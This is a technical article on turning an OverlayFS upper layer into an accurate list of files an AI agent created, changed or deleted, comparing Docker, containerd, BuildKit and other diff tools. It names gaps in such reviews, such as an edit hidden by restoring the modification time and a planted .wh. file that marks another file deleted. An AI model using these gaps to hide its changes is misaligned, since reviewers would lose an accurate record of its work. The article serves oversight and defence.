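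containerd also has code that translates one notation into the other. It treats a 0/0 device as a deletion and turns an opaque directory into the corresponding `.wh.` entry. It looks for the opaque attribute under `trusted.overlay.` and then under `user.overlay.`, and if it gets `ENODATA` for both, it treats the directory as not opaque. On a layer with the default prefix, the code would therefore miss opaque directories if it ran without privileges. It doesn't look for the zero-size whiteouts at all, which is reasonable for a layer that the kernel wrote.

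In a kernel overlay, `.wh.README.md` is an ordinary file name, and an agent can create a file with that name. If someone exported the session as an OCI layer without checking for such names, the file would mark `README.md` as deleted. This is a known limitation of the OCI specification, under which image filesystems can't contain names beginning with `.wh.`.

Some overlay programs that run outside the kernel record deletions as `.wh.` files in their upper layers. libfuse_fs' *whiteout.rs*, from a library for building such filesystems, can use either 0/0 character devices or `.wh.` files, because creating the files requires no special privileges. A reader of an upper layer therefore needs to know which program wrote it.

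### Copies, archives and nested overlays

Copying an upper layer can lose some of its deletion records. A plain `cp -r` can recreate the whiteout devices but doesn't copy extended attributes, so the opaque markers disappear. The copy then shows fewer deletions than the original, with no sign that any are missing. `cp -a` tries to keep the attributes, but it can't copy `trusted.` ones when run by a user who isn't allowed to see them.

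The OCI specification lists `cp -a`, `rsync -aHAX` and `tar` with `--xattrs` as commands that can preserve file attributes. With `--xattrs`, GNU tar saves the attributes it can read, but when extracting, even as root, it restores only those that begin with `user.` unless the command also includes `--xattrs-include='*'`. Extracting an archived upper layer without that option can therefore lose all its opaque markers, even if the archive contains them.

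Tar usually stores one name of a hard-linked object in full and the others as links to it. When whiteouts are hard-linked to each other, a script that searches the archive for device entries might find one and miss hundreds of others stored as links.

OCI layers have the opposite problem, because plain extraction keeps the deletion markers but doesn't delete the files they name. If someone unpacks a layer over an existing directory with ordinary `tar`, `.wh.README.md` appears beside an intact `README.md`. This is why the specification requires tools to apply layers rather than just extract them.

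Copying an upper layer into another overlay is even less reliable. Many containers have an overlay as their root filesystem, so a reviewer who copies an upper layer into a container may be writing to one. That overlay does not allow 0/0 devices to be created, so the copy fails or omits the whiteouts. The same restriction applies to an agent that tries to unpack kernel-style container layers inside its own session.

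Attributes can pass through an overlay if their names are escaped with an extra `overlay.`. An outer overlay presents `trusted.overlay.overlay.opaque` as `trusted.overlay.opaque`, so an inner overlay can use it. Each level of nesting removes one extra prefix. The zero-size whiteout can pass through in the same way, but a device whiteout can't.

An escaped attribute in a session's upper layer belongs to an inner overlay's data and doesn't record a deletion by the session. A comparison should otherwise ignore all names beginning with `trusted.overlay.` or `user.overlay.`, but it should include escaped attributes. The merged view presents them as ordinary attributes, so if an agent added or changed one, the file's metadata changed.

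## What traces do renames and hard links leave?

After an agent renames a file from the lower layer, the upper layer normally holds a full copy at the new path and a whiteout at the old one. Deleting one file and creating another leaves much the same entries, so a plain comparison reports a rename as one deletion and one creation. The traces of a directory rename depend on a mount option, and hard links to the same file can become separate files.

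### Renaming a file

Suppose the agent runs `mv src/main.c src/app.c` in the example project. According to Debian's *dir.c*, a copy of the kernel's rename code from Linux 6.19, the kernel first copies `main.c` into the upper layer under its old name. It then renames the copy and leaves a whiteout at the old name in the same operation. Renaming the 10 GB disk image from earlier therefore takes as much time and space as running `chmod` on it.

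As with deletions, the kernel leaves a whiteout at the old name only if the lower layer has something there. A chain of renames leaves traces only at the first and last names. If the agent renames `main.c` to `tmp.c` and then to `app.c`, nothing remains at `tmp.c`.

| What the session did | What the upper layer holds | Result of a plain comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Renamed `main.c` to `app.c`, a new name | A file at `app.c`, a whiteout at `main.c` | `app.c` created, `main.c` deleted |
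| Renamed `main.c` to `util.c`, replacing a lower-layer file | A file at `util.c`, a whiteout at `main.c` | `util.c` changed, `main.c` deleted |
| Swapped `main.c` and `util.c` | A file at each path, no whiteout | Both changed |
| Created `notes.txt` and renamed it to `todo.txt` | A file at `todo.txt` | `todo.txt` created |

In the second row, the old `util.c` is gone from the merged view, but the list marks it "changed", which a reader could mistake for a small edit.

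Neither the copy-up nor the rename changes the file's modification time. A search for files modified since the session began, such as `find /upper -newer`, will therefore skip a renamed file.

The overlay-based tool `try` reports renames in this way. Lamprou, Zhu and colleagues, in *Controlling Opaque-Component Effects with Semisolates and Try*, compared it with five commands that have a dry-run mode, which prints what a command would do without doing it. For three of the commands, the effects that `try` found in a real run matched the dry run exactly. For `rename`, which renames files in bulk, the dry run printed `a -> b`, while `try` reported `a` as deleted and `b` as created. (The remaining difference was in `try`'s favour, because the dry run of `rsync` left out effects that `try` caught.)

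Lamprou and colleagues call a rename equivalent to a deletion and a creation. This is true of the final state of the files, since applying the changes that `try` had collected gave the same result as running the command directly. But a reviewer sees forty renamed files as eighty lines, with nothing to show which deletion belongs to which creation. YoloFS avoids this by recording renames as they happen.

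### Moving a directory

By default, the kernel refuses to rename a directory that exists in the lower layer. It returns the error `EXDEV`, which normally means that the old and new paths are on different filesystems. Brown notes that programs usually handle this error, and that `mv` responds by copying the whole tree. `mv` then deletes the original. Some programs have no such fallback. In Python, `shutil.move` copies the tree but `os.rename` raises an exception, so an agent can hit an error that wouldn't occur outside the overlay. Directories that the session created move normally.

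The mount option `redirect_dir=on` lets the directory rename succeed. Szeredi, who added the feature, made the moved upper directory point back to the old lower one instead of copying the tree. The kernel copies up the directory without its contents, stores the old location in the attribute `trusted.overlay.redirect`, and moves the directory to its new path.

Suppose the lower layer has a directory `data` with 1,000 files of 1 MB each, and the agent runs `mv data archive`:

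| | `redirect_dir=off` | `redirect_dir=on` |
|---|---|---|
| At `archive` | A directory with 1,000 regular files | An empty directory with the redirect `data` |
| At `data` | One whiteout | One whiteout |
| Space used in the upper layer | Up to 1 GB | Almost none |
| `archive` in the merged view | 1,000 files | 1,000 files |
| Report by a reader who ignores redirects | 1,000 files created, 1,000 deleted | One empty directory created, 1,000 files deleted |

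The report in the bottom right cell wrongly lists 1,000 files as deleted by the agent. All of them still exist under `archive`.

If the agent then edits `archive/jan.csv` and deletes `archive/feb.csv`, the upper `archive` contains one file and one whiteout. A reader who looks for `archive/jan.csv` in the lower layer won't find it, and will mistakenly report a new file in a nearly empty directory. The whiteout will seem to hide a file that never existed. To interpret the two entries correctly, the reader has to compare them with `data/jan.csv` and `data/feb.csv` in the lower layer.

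To handle redirects, a script should walk the upper layer from the top and track the lower path that each directory corresponds to. When a directory is renamed within the same parent, the kernel writes a redirect without a slash, which replaces only the last part of that path. For a move to another parent, it writes a full path from the root of the overlay, starting with a slash.

For example, the agent might rename `data` to `archive`, then rename `archive/raw` to `archive/input`. The redirect on `input` is `raw`, and its parent, `archive`, corresponds to `data` in the lower layer, so the lower path is `data/raw`. If the agent instead moved `archive/raw` to the top of the project, the redirect would be `/data/raw`, because the kernel applies earlier redirects when it builds a full path. Renaming the same directory again doesn't change which lower directory it points to.

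Full paths can be at most 256 bytes long by default. If a path is longer, the kernel returns `EXDEV` and `mv` copies the tree, so one upper layer can contain both renamed and copied directories.

Redirects, like metacopy, can be on by default, so it isn't safe to assume they are off. Szeredi (2016) guessed that Linux distributions would enable them. Mount scripts may also do so. Hello71's *tmpoverlay*, which creates overlays in memory, automatically detects optimization options, including `redirect_dir`, `metacopy` and `index`. The module's current default is in `/sys/module/overlay/parameters/redirect_dir`.

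Szeredi's commit for the `user.overlay.` prefix disabled redirects and metacopy on mounts that use it, because a user could edit those attributes by hand and gain privileges.

Mounting with `redirect_dir=off` is simplest for a session that someone will review, though moving large directories will be slow. For an upper layer that already has redirects, ManKier's *Package overlayfs-tools* describes a `deref` command that copies the changes into a new upper layer, unfolding redirected directories and metacopy files. The new layer is easier to read but lacks the redirects that recorded the moves.

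### Redirects on files

Zhong and colleagues give slow renames as one reason OverlayFS is a poor fit for agents. They add in a footnote that `redirect_dir` helps with directories but "does not apply to file renames".

The kernel source confirms that a renamed file gets no redirect when `redirect_dir=on` is set by itself. The kernel copies all of the file's data to the upper layer before the rename, so the file no longer depends on the lower layer.

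The statement is wrong with `metacopy=on`, which requires redirects and normally turns them on. A rename doesn't ask for write access to the file's data, so the Linux kernel's copy-up code copies only the metadata. The rename code then sets a redirect on any object that still depends on the lower layer, whether or not it is a directory. Goyal's commit made metadata-only files count as such objects so that they would get redirects. In the accompanying patch from March 2018, Goyal explains that the redirect helps the kernel find the file's data in the lower layer.

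After `mv disk.img old.img` on such a mount, the upper layer has a whiteout at `disk.img` and a file at `old.img` that shows a size of 10 GB but contains no data. The file has the metacopy attribute and the redirect `disk.img`, so its data is at `disk.img` in the lower layer. A reader who knows about metacopy but not redirects would look for the data at `old.img` in the lower layer, which doesn't exist.

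The objection that OverlayFS copies too much data holds for its default settings, but metacopy avoids most of that copying. Metacopy also makes the upper layer harder to read, and it can make a file rename fail with `EXDEV` if the redirect would be too long.

A redirect on a file does not prove that the file was renamed. Goyal notes that the kernel also sets one when a process creates a hard link to a metadata-only file. After a hard link the old name normally still exists, whereas a rename removes it. If a program later writes to the file, the kernel removes the metacopy attribute but leaves the redirect, which can then still show an old name even though the file no longer needs it.

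### Hard links

On an ordinary filesystem, a change made through one of a file's hard-linked names is visible through all the others.

Suppose `config.json` and `deploy/config.json` are two names for one inode in the lower layer, and the agent appends a line to `config.json`. With `index=off`, the usual default, copy-up breaks the link. The upper layer gets an independent copy of `config.json`, and `deploy/config.json` keeps its old contents in the merged view.

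A change list with one changed file is correct for this session. But the same command would have changed both files if the agent had worked directly on the project, so a test that reads `deploy/config.json` could give a different result inside the overlay. This difference can protect the user when an agent patches a package file that pnpm has hard-linked from its shared store. Inside the overlay, the patch doesn't change the store. Outside it, an in-place edit would affect every project that links to the same file.

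With `index=on`, the names still refer to the same file. The kernel puts the copy in an index directory inside the work directory, under a name derived from the lower inode's file handle, and hard-links it into the upper layer as `config.json`. When a program opens `deploy/config.json`, the kernel finds the copy through the index and returns the new contents.

This creates a problem for anyone reading the upper layer. The kernel adds `deploy/config.json` to the upper layer only when a process requests a copy-up through that name, for instance by opening it for writing. Until then, both files have changed in the merged view but only one has an entry in the upper layer. A script can find the missing name by searching the lower layer for other names of the same inode:

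```
find /lower -samefile /lower/config.json
```

It needs to do this for every changed file that has more than one name in the lower layer. Comparing the merged view with the lower layer also works.

The index has other drawbacks. Brown lists what it requires of the lower filesystem, including support for NFS file handles and a valid UUID (a unique identifier for the filesystem), and the mount fails without these. The kernel also stores a handle for the root of the lower layer in the upper one and checks it at every later mount. If a reviewer copies the layers to another disk or machine, the check fails and the overlay won't mount with the index on. Unless the project depends on hard links, `index=off` is the better choice for a session that someone will review.

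Hard links that the agent creates are easier to find. After `ln README.md GUIDE.md`, the kernel has copied up `README.md` and given the copy a second name. A comparison shows `README.md` as unchanged and `GUIDE.md` as created. This command lists the regular files in the upper layer that have more than one name, with their inode numbers:

```
find /upper -type f -links +1 -printf '%i %P\n'
```

Lines with the same inode number are names for the same file. The search is limited to regular files because whiteouts for unrelated files often share an inode. With `index=on`, the link in the index also adds to a file's link count, so a file with only one visible name can appear in the output.

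### Inferring a rename

To report `main.c -> app.c` instead of a deletion and a creation, a script has to match the two entries. A redirect, if there is one, gives the old location directly. Otherwise the script can check the origin attribute, the inode number or the contents.

For each deleted path, a script can get the lower file's handle with the system call `name_to_handle_at` and compare it with the handle in the origin attribute on `app.c`. The handles still match after later edits if the program writes to the existing file. The method fails where the attribute is missing or empty, as it is for most hard-linked files and on mounts made by unprivileged users. It also fails for files in a directory that `mv` copied, because `mv` wrote them from scratch.

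A script can record inode numbers in the merged view before the session and look for them at new paths afterwards, while the overlay is still mounted. It has to use the merged view, which can keep a file's original number after copy-up, because the copy in `/upper` is a new inode and its number can't be matched to the one in `/lower`. According to Brown's table of inode properties, this method is dependable if all layers are on one filesystem. Otherwise, it requires the `xino` option, which combines the inode number with a number for the filesystem, and enough unused bits in the inode number to hold both. The method doesn't require root, but it fails for many of the same files because it also depends on the origin attribute.

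A script can look for renames without attributes or a mounted overlay by hashing the contents of each deleted lower file and each new upper file, and treating equal hashes as a possible rename. Comparing sizes first avoids reading most of the files. Hashes work well for a directory that `mv` copied. If 1,000 deleted files match 1,000 new ones with the same relative paths, the directory almost certainly moved. But a file no longer matches if a single byte has changed, and hashes can't distinguish identical files, such as the dozens of empty `__init__.py` files that a Python project may have.

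| What the session did | Origin or inode number | Content hash |
|---|---|---|
| Renamed a file | Match | Match |
| Renamed a file, then appended a line | Match | No match |
| Renamed a file, then edited it with `sed -i` | No match | No match |
| Moved a directory that `mv` had to copy | No match | Match |
| Renamed one of several identical files | Match | Several possible matches |
| Renamed a hard-linked file with `index=off` | No match | Match |

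The third row is likely to be common in agent sessions because `sed -i` and many editors save a file by writing a temporary file and renaming it over the original. If the agent renames `main.c` to `app.c` and then edits it this way, the temporary file replaces the copy that had the origin attribute. This leaves a whiteout at `main.c` and an unrelated inode at `app.c` with different contents.

Only a similarity comparison can still connect the old and new files. Git detects renames this way, and by default treats two files as a rename if they are at least 50% similar. Such a low threshold can also pair unrelated files that share a long licence header or other boilerplate.

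Saving through a temporary file can also suggest a rename that a user wouldn't recognise. `sed -i.bak` renames the original `main.c` to `main.c.bak` and puts the edited version at `main.c`. The origin attribute and the hash both connect `main.c.bak` with the old `main.c`, but most people would say the agent edited the file and kept a backup. A script can avoid this mistake by reporting a rename only if the old path no longer exists in the merged view. But this rule would also hide the swap of `main.c` and `util.c`, since both paths still exist.

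Every method of detecting renames can be wrong, so a script should keep both the deletion and the creation in the list and note the suspected rename beside them. A wrong guess then adds a misleading note but doesn't hide a deleted file.

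## How is an upper layer turned into a list of created, changed and deleted files?

To build the list, a script compares what the lower layer has at each path with what the merged view shows there after the session. If only the merged view has an object at the path, the session created it. If only the lower layer has one, the session deleted it. If both have one and the two differ, the session changed it. The script can start from the upper layer's entries and skip nearly everything else in the tree.

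### The algorithm

For each path, the pseudocode below uses up to four objects:

- `U` is the entry in the upper layer.
- `O`, for old, is the lower-layer object at the same path.
- `S`, for source, is the lower-layer object that the kernel combines with `U`. It is normally the same as `O`, but a redirect can point to another path, and a whiteout or an opaque marker leaves no source at all.
- `N`, for new, is what the merged view shows.

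```
visit(path, U, S):
    O = the lower-layer object at path, or NONE
    if U is a whiteout:   N = NONE
    else if U exists:     N = U
    else:                 N = S

    if O exists and N does not:          report path as DELETED
    else if N exists and O does not:     report path as CREATED
    else if both exist:
        if their types differ:           report path as DELETED, then as CREATED
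        else if differs(O, N, S):        report path as CHANGED
    if N and S exist and S is not O:     add the note "may come from S"

    if U and O are directories and S is O:
        names = the names in U
    else:
        names = the names in whichever of O, U and S are directories
    for each name in names:
        U2 = the entry called name in U, or NONE
        visit(path/name, U2, source(U2, S, name))

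source(U2, S, name):
    if U2 is a whiteout or an opaque directory:   return NONE
    r = the redirect on U2, or name if there is none
    if r starts with "/":   T = the lower-layer object at r, or NONE
    else:                   T = the entry called r in S, or NONE
    if U2 exists and only one of U2 and T is a directory:   return NONE
    return T

differs(O, N, S):
    compare owner, group, permissions and extended attributes,
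        ignoring OverlayFS's own markers
    for a symbolic link, compare the target
    for a device, compare the device number
    for a regular file, compare the size, then the bytes
        (if N has the metacopy attribute, read its bytes from S)
    return TRUE if anything differs
```

The script walks the contents of the upper layer's top directory but skips the directory itself. Whoever set up the session created that directory, so its permissions may differ from those of the lower one even if the agent didn't change them. To detect a `chmod` on the project's top directory, the script can save the directory's metadata before the session starts.

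In an ordinary merged directory, the script reads only the names in the upper layer. If the session deleted, replaced or moved the directory, the script also has to list the contents of the corresponding lower directory.

The script adds no entry to the list for a whiteout if the lower layer has nothing at the same path, which happens inside moved directories. In the earlier example, the whiteout at `archive/feb.csv` hides `data/feb.csv`, and the script reports that deletion when it reaches the whiteout at `data`.

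The script must not follow symbolic links, even in the middle of a path. Suppose the lower layer has a link `vendor` that leads to `../shared`, and the agent replaces it with a real directory containing a new file, `x.js`. An ordinary lookup of `vendor/x.js` in the lower layer would follow the old link and find `../shared/x.js`, so the script would list the new file as changed. The script also shouldn't open named pipes, because opening one can block until another program opens it for writing.

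If there are several lower layers, it is easiest to mount them together read-only, without the upper layer, and treat the result as a single lower layer. The kernel then applies any whiteouts in those layers. On a mount with `index=on`, the script also has to add the other names of each changed hard-linked file to the list.

The table gives the outcome for each combination:

| Upper-layer entry | Lower layer at the same path | Result |
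|---|---|---|
| Whiteout | Nothing | No entry |
| Whiteout | File, link or special file | Deleted |
| Whiteout | Directory | Directory and everything in it deleted |
| File, link or special file | Nothing | Created |
| File, link or special file | Same type, no difference | No entry |
| File, link or special file | Same type, some difference | Changed |
| File, link or special file | Another type | Old object deleted, with any contents, and new one created |
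| Directory without markers | Directory | Changed only if its own metadata differs; continue with the upper names |
| Opaque directory | Directory | Changed only if its own metadata differs; compare all names in both |
| Opaque directory | Nothing | Directory and everything in it created |
| Directory with a redirect | Nothing | Created, with the contents of the lower directory that the redirect names |
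| File with the metacopy attribute | File | Compare metadata; take the data from the lower layer |

### A worked session

Suppose the lower layer holds `src/a.py`, `src/b.py`, `run.sh`, `data.bin` (2 GB), `README.md`, `build/old.o`, `notes.txt`, and `notes-copy.txt`, which is a hard link to `notes.txt`. The upper layer starts empty, and the mount has `redirect_dir`, `metacopy` and `index` turned off.

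The agent edits `a.py`, deletes `b.py` and makes `run.sh` executable. A program opens `data.bin` for reading and writing but writes nothing. The agent then renames `README.md` to `docs.md`, replaces `build` with a new directory containing `new.o`, and appends a line to `notes.txt`. It also creates `tmp.log` and then deletes it.

In the table's naive list, each whiteout counts as a deletion. Any other entry counts as changed if the lower layer has the same path, and as created if it doesn't.

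| Path | In the upper layer | Naive list | Corrected list |
|---|---|---|---|
| `src/` | Directory | Changed | No entry |
| `src/a.py` | Full copy with the edit | Changed | Changed (contents) |
| `src/b.py` | Whiteout | Deleted | Deleted |
| `run.sh` | Full copy with new permissions | Changed | Changed (permissions only) |
| `data.bin` | Full 2 GB copy | Changed | No entry |
| `README.md` | Whiteout | Deleted | Deleted |
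| `docs.md` | Full copy | Created | Created (probably renamed from `README.md`) |
| `build/` | Opaque directory | Changed | No entry |
| `build/new.o` | File | Created | Created |
| `build/old.o` | Nothing | Missing | Deleted |
| `notes.txt` | Full copy with the new line | Changed | Changed (contents) |
| `notes-copy.txt` | Nothing | No entry | No entry |
| `tmp.log` | Nothing | No entry | No entry |

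The naive list has ten entries. Three of them (`src/`, `data.bin` and `build/`) are wrong or redundant, and the deletion of `build/old.o` is missing, so the corrected list has eight entries.

The script finds `build/old.o` by listing both versions of the opaque `build` directory. The directory gets no entry if its owner and permissions are the same as before, although a tool could reasonably note that the directory is new.

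The walk reports `README.md` and `docs.md` separately, and the suggested rename comes from a later matching step.

The corrected list rightly omits `notes-copy.txt`, because copy-up broke its hard link to `notes.txt`. With `index=on`, the file would have changed under both names, and the corrected list would have nine entries.

### Timestamps or bytes

Proving that `data.bin` is unchanged requires reading 2 GB from each layer. At 500 MB/s from a single disk, this takes eight seconds. Container tools avoid most such reads by relying on files' modification times.

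The best-documented version of this shortcut is in continuity, a library of filesystem functions from the containerd project. containerd's function `sameFile` compares two objects in this order:

1. If both have the same inode on the same filesystem, they are the same.
2. If their type, permissions, owner, group or device number differ, they are different. The same goes for the `security.capability` attribute.
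3. Directories that pass these tests count as the same.
4. For anything else, a different size or a modification time in a different second means that they are different.
5. If both modification times fall on an exact second, with zero nanoseconds, the function compares the bytes. For symbolic links it compares the targets.
6. Otherwise, the objects are the same if the nanoseconds match, and different if they don't.

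The fifth step exists because many tar archives store times only to the second, so the timestamps of files unpacked from them can't distinguish two edits made in the same second. Chromium's older copy of the library compared bytes if either time had zero nanoseconds. The current code does so only if both times have zero nanoseconds, although a comment in containerd's source still describes the older rule.

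The shortcut can report false changes and miss real ones. If an agent deletes a file and then restores it with `git checkout`, the shortcut reports a change because the modification time is new. This is mostly a nuisance, but missing a real edit is more serious. If an agent changes `timeout = 30` to `timeout = 90` and then restores the old modification time with `touch -r`, the size and time both match, so the shortcut treats the file as unchanged unless the time falls on an exact second.

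Docker's developers knew about this. According to a comment in the source code of Moby, the open-source project behind Docker, the comparison fails only if some code "intentionally hides a change by setting back mtime". That risk is reasonable for someone packaging their own container, but less so for someone checking what an agent did.

People also reset timestamps for innocent reasons. In a bug report on GitHub, a user of BuildKit, the program behind `docker build`, describes giving files fixed timestamps so that repeated builds would produce identical images. BuildKit then reused cached data for files whose contents had changed but whose name, size and time hadn't. The report concerns BuildKit's cache for copied files, but BuildKit's overlay comparison also assumes that a file is unchanged if its name, size and time are the same.

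For an agent session, it is safer to compare the bytes whenever the sizes match. This is practical because the script walks the upper layer and only needs to read files with an entry there. If the sizes differ, the contents have changed and the script doesn't need to compare bytes. If the sizes match, it can stop at the first byte that differs. The comparison takes longest for large files whose contents are unchanged, because the script has to read them to the end.

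The tool also has to decide how to treat files with a new modification time but identical contents. BuildKit counts them as changed but ignores new access and change times, according to Debian's *merge-diff.md*, a copy of BuildKit's documentation. Counting them makes sense for images, since an unpacked image should have the right dates. A reviewer would usually rather not see such files among the real edits, but they can matter because `make` uses modification times to decide what to rebuild. Listing them in a separate group is a good compromise.

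### Walking the upper layer or both trees

A script can instead walk the lower layer and the merged view side by side and compare every path, so it doesn't have to interpret OverlayFS's markers in the upper layer.

| | Walk of the upper layer | Walk of both trees |
|---|---|---|
| Cost depends on | Entries in the upper layer, plus replaced, deleted and moved directories | Size of the whole project |
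| Needs root on a default mount | Yes, for the markers | Only for files the user can't read |
| Needs a mounted overlay | No | Yes |
| Comparing bytes | Usually affordable | Reads the whole project twice |
| An unfamiliar marker | May produce a wrong list without an error | The kernel handles it |
| Hard-linked names with `index=on` | Needs an extra search | Finds them |

In a project with 500,000 files and directories, the full comparison makes about a million metadata lookups. This takes five seconds if each lookup takes an assumed 5 microseconds from memory, or 100 seconds if each takes 100 microseconds because the data is on disk. The worked session has ten upper-layer entries, so walking the upper layer would be almost immediate, apart from reading `data.bin`.

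Some tools speed up the full comparison by checking inode numbers. A function in Debian's *changes_linux.go*, a source file from the containers/storage library that Podman uses, skips looking up any name with the same inode number in both trees on the same device. According to a comment in the code, avoiding these lookups can save "up to seconds on large images". The shortcut doesn't help when one tree is a lower layer and the other is its merged view, because directories in an overlay have the overlay's own device number.

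Timestamps that fall on an exact second also slow the full comparison, because under containerd's rule the script has to read every untouched file with such a timestamp in both trees. These reads are much rarer in a walk of the upper layer, according to a comment in Debian's *overlay_linux.go*, a copy of BuildKit's overlay code. They happen there only if something copied the file up without changing it, for instance by renaming it and then renaming it back.

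A script can combine the two methods by building the list from the upper layer, comparing bytes, and then walking both trees to compare only names, types and permissions. If the walk finds a deletion that isn't on the list, the script probably missed an opaque directory or a redirect. The walk reads no file contents, so it is practical even for large projects.

### `docker diff`

Container software faces the same problem when it saves a container's changes as a new image layer or shows them to a user. According to Debian's *container_diff.md*, `docker diff` prints one line per path, beginning with `A` for added, `C` for changed or `D` for deleted. Docker gets this list by comparing the original image's file tree with the container's. In Debian's *image_changes.go*, for example, it mounts both and walks through them together.

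If the files from the worked session were at the top of a container's filesystem, the output would contain these lines, though perhaps in another order:

```
C /src
C /src/a.py
D /src/b.py
C /run.sh
D /README.md
A /docs.md
C /build
A /build/new.o
D /build/old.o
C /notes.txt
```

The list includes all eight real changes and omits `data.bin`. The two extra lines, `/src` and `/build`, appear because Docker adds every directory in which something changed. According to the comment in Moby's code, Docker needs these entries to save and restore permissions properly. These directory entries can make up most of a short list. In the example in Arch Linux's *podman-container-diff(1)* (2021), the manual page for Podman's equivalent command, one new file comes with three lines for its parent directories.

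To build this list, Docker compares each file's permissions, owner, device number, size, modification time and `security.capability` attribute, but never its contents. The output would therefore omit the edit from `timeout = 30` to `timeout = 90` with a restored date. Debian's *changes_unix.go* shows that Docker ignores the size and modification time of directories, because directory times had turned out to be a poor measure of change in an earlier bug report (issue 9874 in Moby's tracker).

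Docker also doesn't list the individual files in a removed directory. If an agent deletes a directory with 12,000 files, `docker diff` prints a single `D` line. If the agent replaces it with a symbolic link, `docker diff` prints a single `C` line and no deletions. This is enough for building an image, since removing or replacing a directory always removes its contents. But a reviewer may need to know what those contents were, so the algorithm above lists each deleted file.

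### containerd's two methods

containerd normally compares both trees too. A comment in Debian's *differ.go*, which contains this default method, explains that it relies on no special features of the mounts and should work with any filesystem. For the worked session it would report the same eight changes, plus `notes-copy.txt` with the label "unmodified". The library does this for unchanged files with more than one name. A script that counted every reported path as a change would get this one wrong.

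containerd's continuity library also has a function for overlays, `DiffDirChanges`, that walks only the upper layer and doesn't compare files. It marks any upper-layer file as modified if the lower layer has something at the same path, so `data.bin` would be on the list. For the replaced `build` directory, it reports an opaque marker that an image layer can store, but doesn't list `build/old.o` by name.

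The way this function looks up paths in the lower layer causes two more problems. The lookup follows symbolic links, so it treats a link whose target is missing as if the link didn't exist. If an agent deletes such a link, the function reports the whiteout as an added file. The function also stops with an error if the agent replaced a file with a non-empty directory. Looking for `config/new.json` when `config` is a file in the lower layer returns `ENOTDIR`, which the function doesn't treat as "not found".

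### BuildKit's `Changes` function

BuildKit walks the upper layer and would return exactly the corrected list for the worked session. For each entry, its function `Changes` does the following:

1. If a directory has a redirect, the function stops with an error.
2. If the entry is a whiteout, the function reports a deletion, or skips the entry if the lower layer has nothing at that path.
3. If the entry is anything else, the function looks for the same path in the lower layer. If there is nothing there, it reports an addition. Otherwise, it applies containerd's timestamp rule and drops the entry if it finds no difference.
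4. If a directory is opaque and also exists in the lower layer, the function compares the two versions in full, then continues the walk after that directory.

The full comparison in step 4 requires a view of the upper layer's files without whiteouts, so BuildKit mounts a second overlay with the upper layer on top of an empty directory. The kernel hides the whiteouts, and the empty directory adds no files. This view is called `upperdirView` in the function's documentation on pkg.go.dev's *overlay* (2026). In the worked session, BuildKit would compare the original `build` directory with `build` in this view and find that `old.o` is gone and `new.o` is new.

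Before it starts, BuildKit checks the overlay's mount options against a list of those it can interpret. If it finds one that isn't listed, such as `metacopy=on`, it falls back to comparing both trees. The error for redirects is inconvenient, but it lets the user choose another method. If the user got an incomplete list of files instead, they might not notice that any were missing.

The timestamp rule is BuildKit's main weakness for tracking an agent session. BuildKit would miss an edit that kept the file the same size if the file's modification time was then restored, unless both timestamps fell on an exact second. It would also miss changes to most extended attributes, because it compares only `security.capability`.

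### Opaque directories in Docker and containers/storage

Docker also used to read the upper layer for `docker diff`. McGowan's *Update overlay2 to use naive diff for changes* switched it to the full comparison, which Docker's developers call the "naive diff", because the old function didn't handle opaque directories correctly. Moby merged the change in pull request 37313.

The old function reported every opaque directory as deleted. For the example session, it would have listed `build` as deleted and `build/new.o` as added, and omitted `build/old.o`. It would also have reported some new directories as deleted, since these can be opaque too.

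Docker had already stopped relying on the upper layer on some systems. McGowan's *Use naive diff for overlay2 when opaque copy up bug present* added a check for an old kernel bug that mistakenly copied opaque markers into the upper layer. Docker used the full comparison on kernels with the bug. According to a code comment in Moby's pull request 42188, the same applies to kernels built with redirects turned on.

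The containers/storage library still has a function that reads the upper layer, with a partial fix. Before reporting an opaque directory as deleted, the function checks whether any lower layer has a directory at that path, so it no longer reports new directories as deleted. It still reports the replaced `build` directory as deleted and omits `build/old.o`. As Debian's *changes.go* shows, it also marks every file that exists in both layers as changed, including `data.bin`.

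The same library can compare both trees, and in that mode it checks more than Docker does. It compares the targets of symbolic links and all attributes beginning with `user.`, but it still uses size and modification time to decide whether a file's contents have changed.

The table compares the functions on the cases that matter most for an agent session:

| Case | `docker diff` | containerd, both trees | containerd, upper layer | BuildKit | containers/storage, upper layer |
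|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New permissions only | Reported | Reported | Reported | Reported | Reported |
| New `user.` attribute only | Missed | Missed | Reported | Missed | Reported |
| Unchanged copy, such as `data.bin` | Left out | Left out | Reported as a change | Left out | Reported as a change |
| Same-size edit with the old date restored | Missed | Missed, unless both times fall on an exact second | Reported | Missed, unless both times fall on an exact second | Reported |
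| `build/old.o` | Reported | Reported | Hidden behind an opaque marker | Reported | Hidden behind the deletion of `build` |
| Directory with a redirect | Handled by the kernel | Handled by the kernel | Not checked | Error | Not checked |

The two functions that never compare files are better at catching attribute changes and files whose dates were restored, because they report every file in the upper layer. A script can use their results as a list of candidates for a byte comparison, provided it handles opaque directories and redirects separately.

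All five can report ordinary special files, such as a new named pipe. The functions that compare objects also compare device numbers, so they detect when one device replaces another.

Small mistakes in these comparisons can go unnoticed for a while. In *vendor*, van Stijn describes an update that fixed continuity's `sameFile`, which hadn't recognised two empty files as the same. Projects often contain many empty files, so a script's tests should include a pair of them.

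### A ready-made tool

For a simple overlay, overlayfs-tools may be enough. Its `diff` command lists the files that actually changed and leaves out unnecessary copies. According to a copy of its documentation on GitHub, *overlayfs-tools*, the program reports an opaque directory as the whole old directory being deleted and a new one added. For the worked session, the entry for `build` would therefore be correct but not very informative. The `--verbose` option, described in ManKier's *overlay*, lists every file in a directory that exists in only one version.

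According to its documentation on GitHub, the program supports only one lower layer and only regular files and directories, so it isn't suitable for an overlay with device files or sockets. It needs root, and its developers recommend unmounting the overlay first.

The worked session is a useful test for any tool and takes a few minutes to recreate. A tool that lists `data.bin` or omits `build/old.o` will make the same mistakes on a real session. Adding a same-size edit with a restored date, a directory replaced by a symbolic link, and a directory renamed with `redirect_dir=on` would test for most of the other errors described here.

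## How is an agent session run so that its file changes land in an upper layer?

The agent has to start after the overlay is mounted, in an environment where it can write to the covered files only through the merged view. The upper layer can hold only changes made inside the directories the overlay covers, so the main decision is which directories to cover.

### Project, whole filesystem or container

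The simplest arrangement is one overlay over the project directory. The upper layer then receives changes to source files, build output, `.env` and `.git`, but not changes outside the project, such as a line that an installer adds to `~/.bashrc`. If the rest of the filesystem is writable, that line goes into the user's real file. If it is read-only, the edit fails. A strict read-only rule usually needs exceptions, though, because package managers keep caches in the home directory and agents save their settings there.

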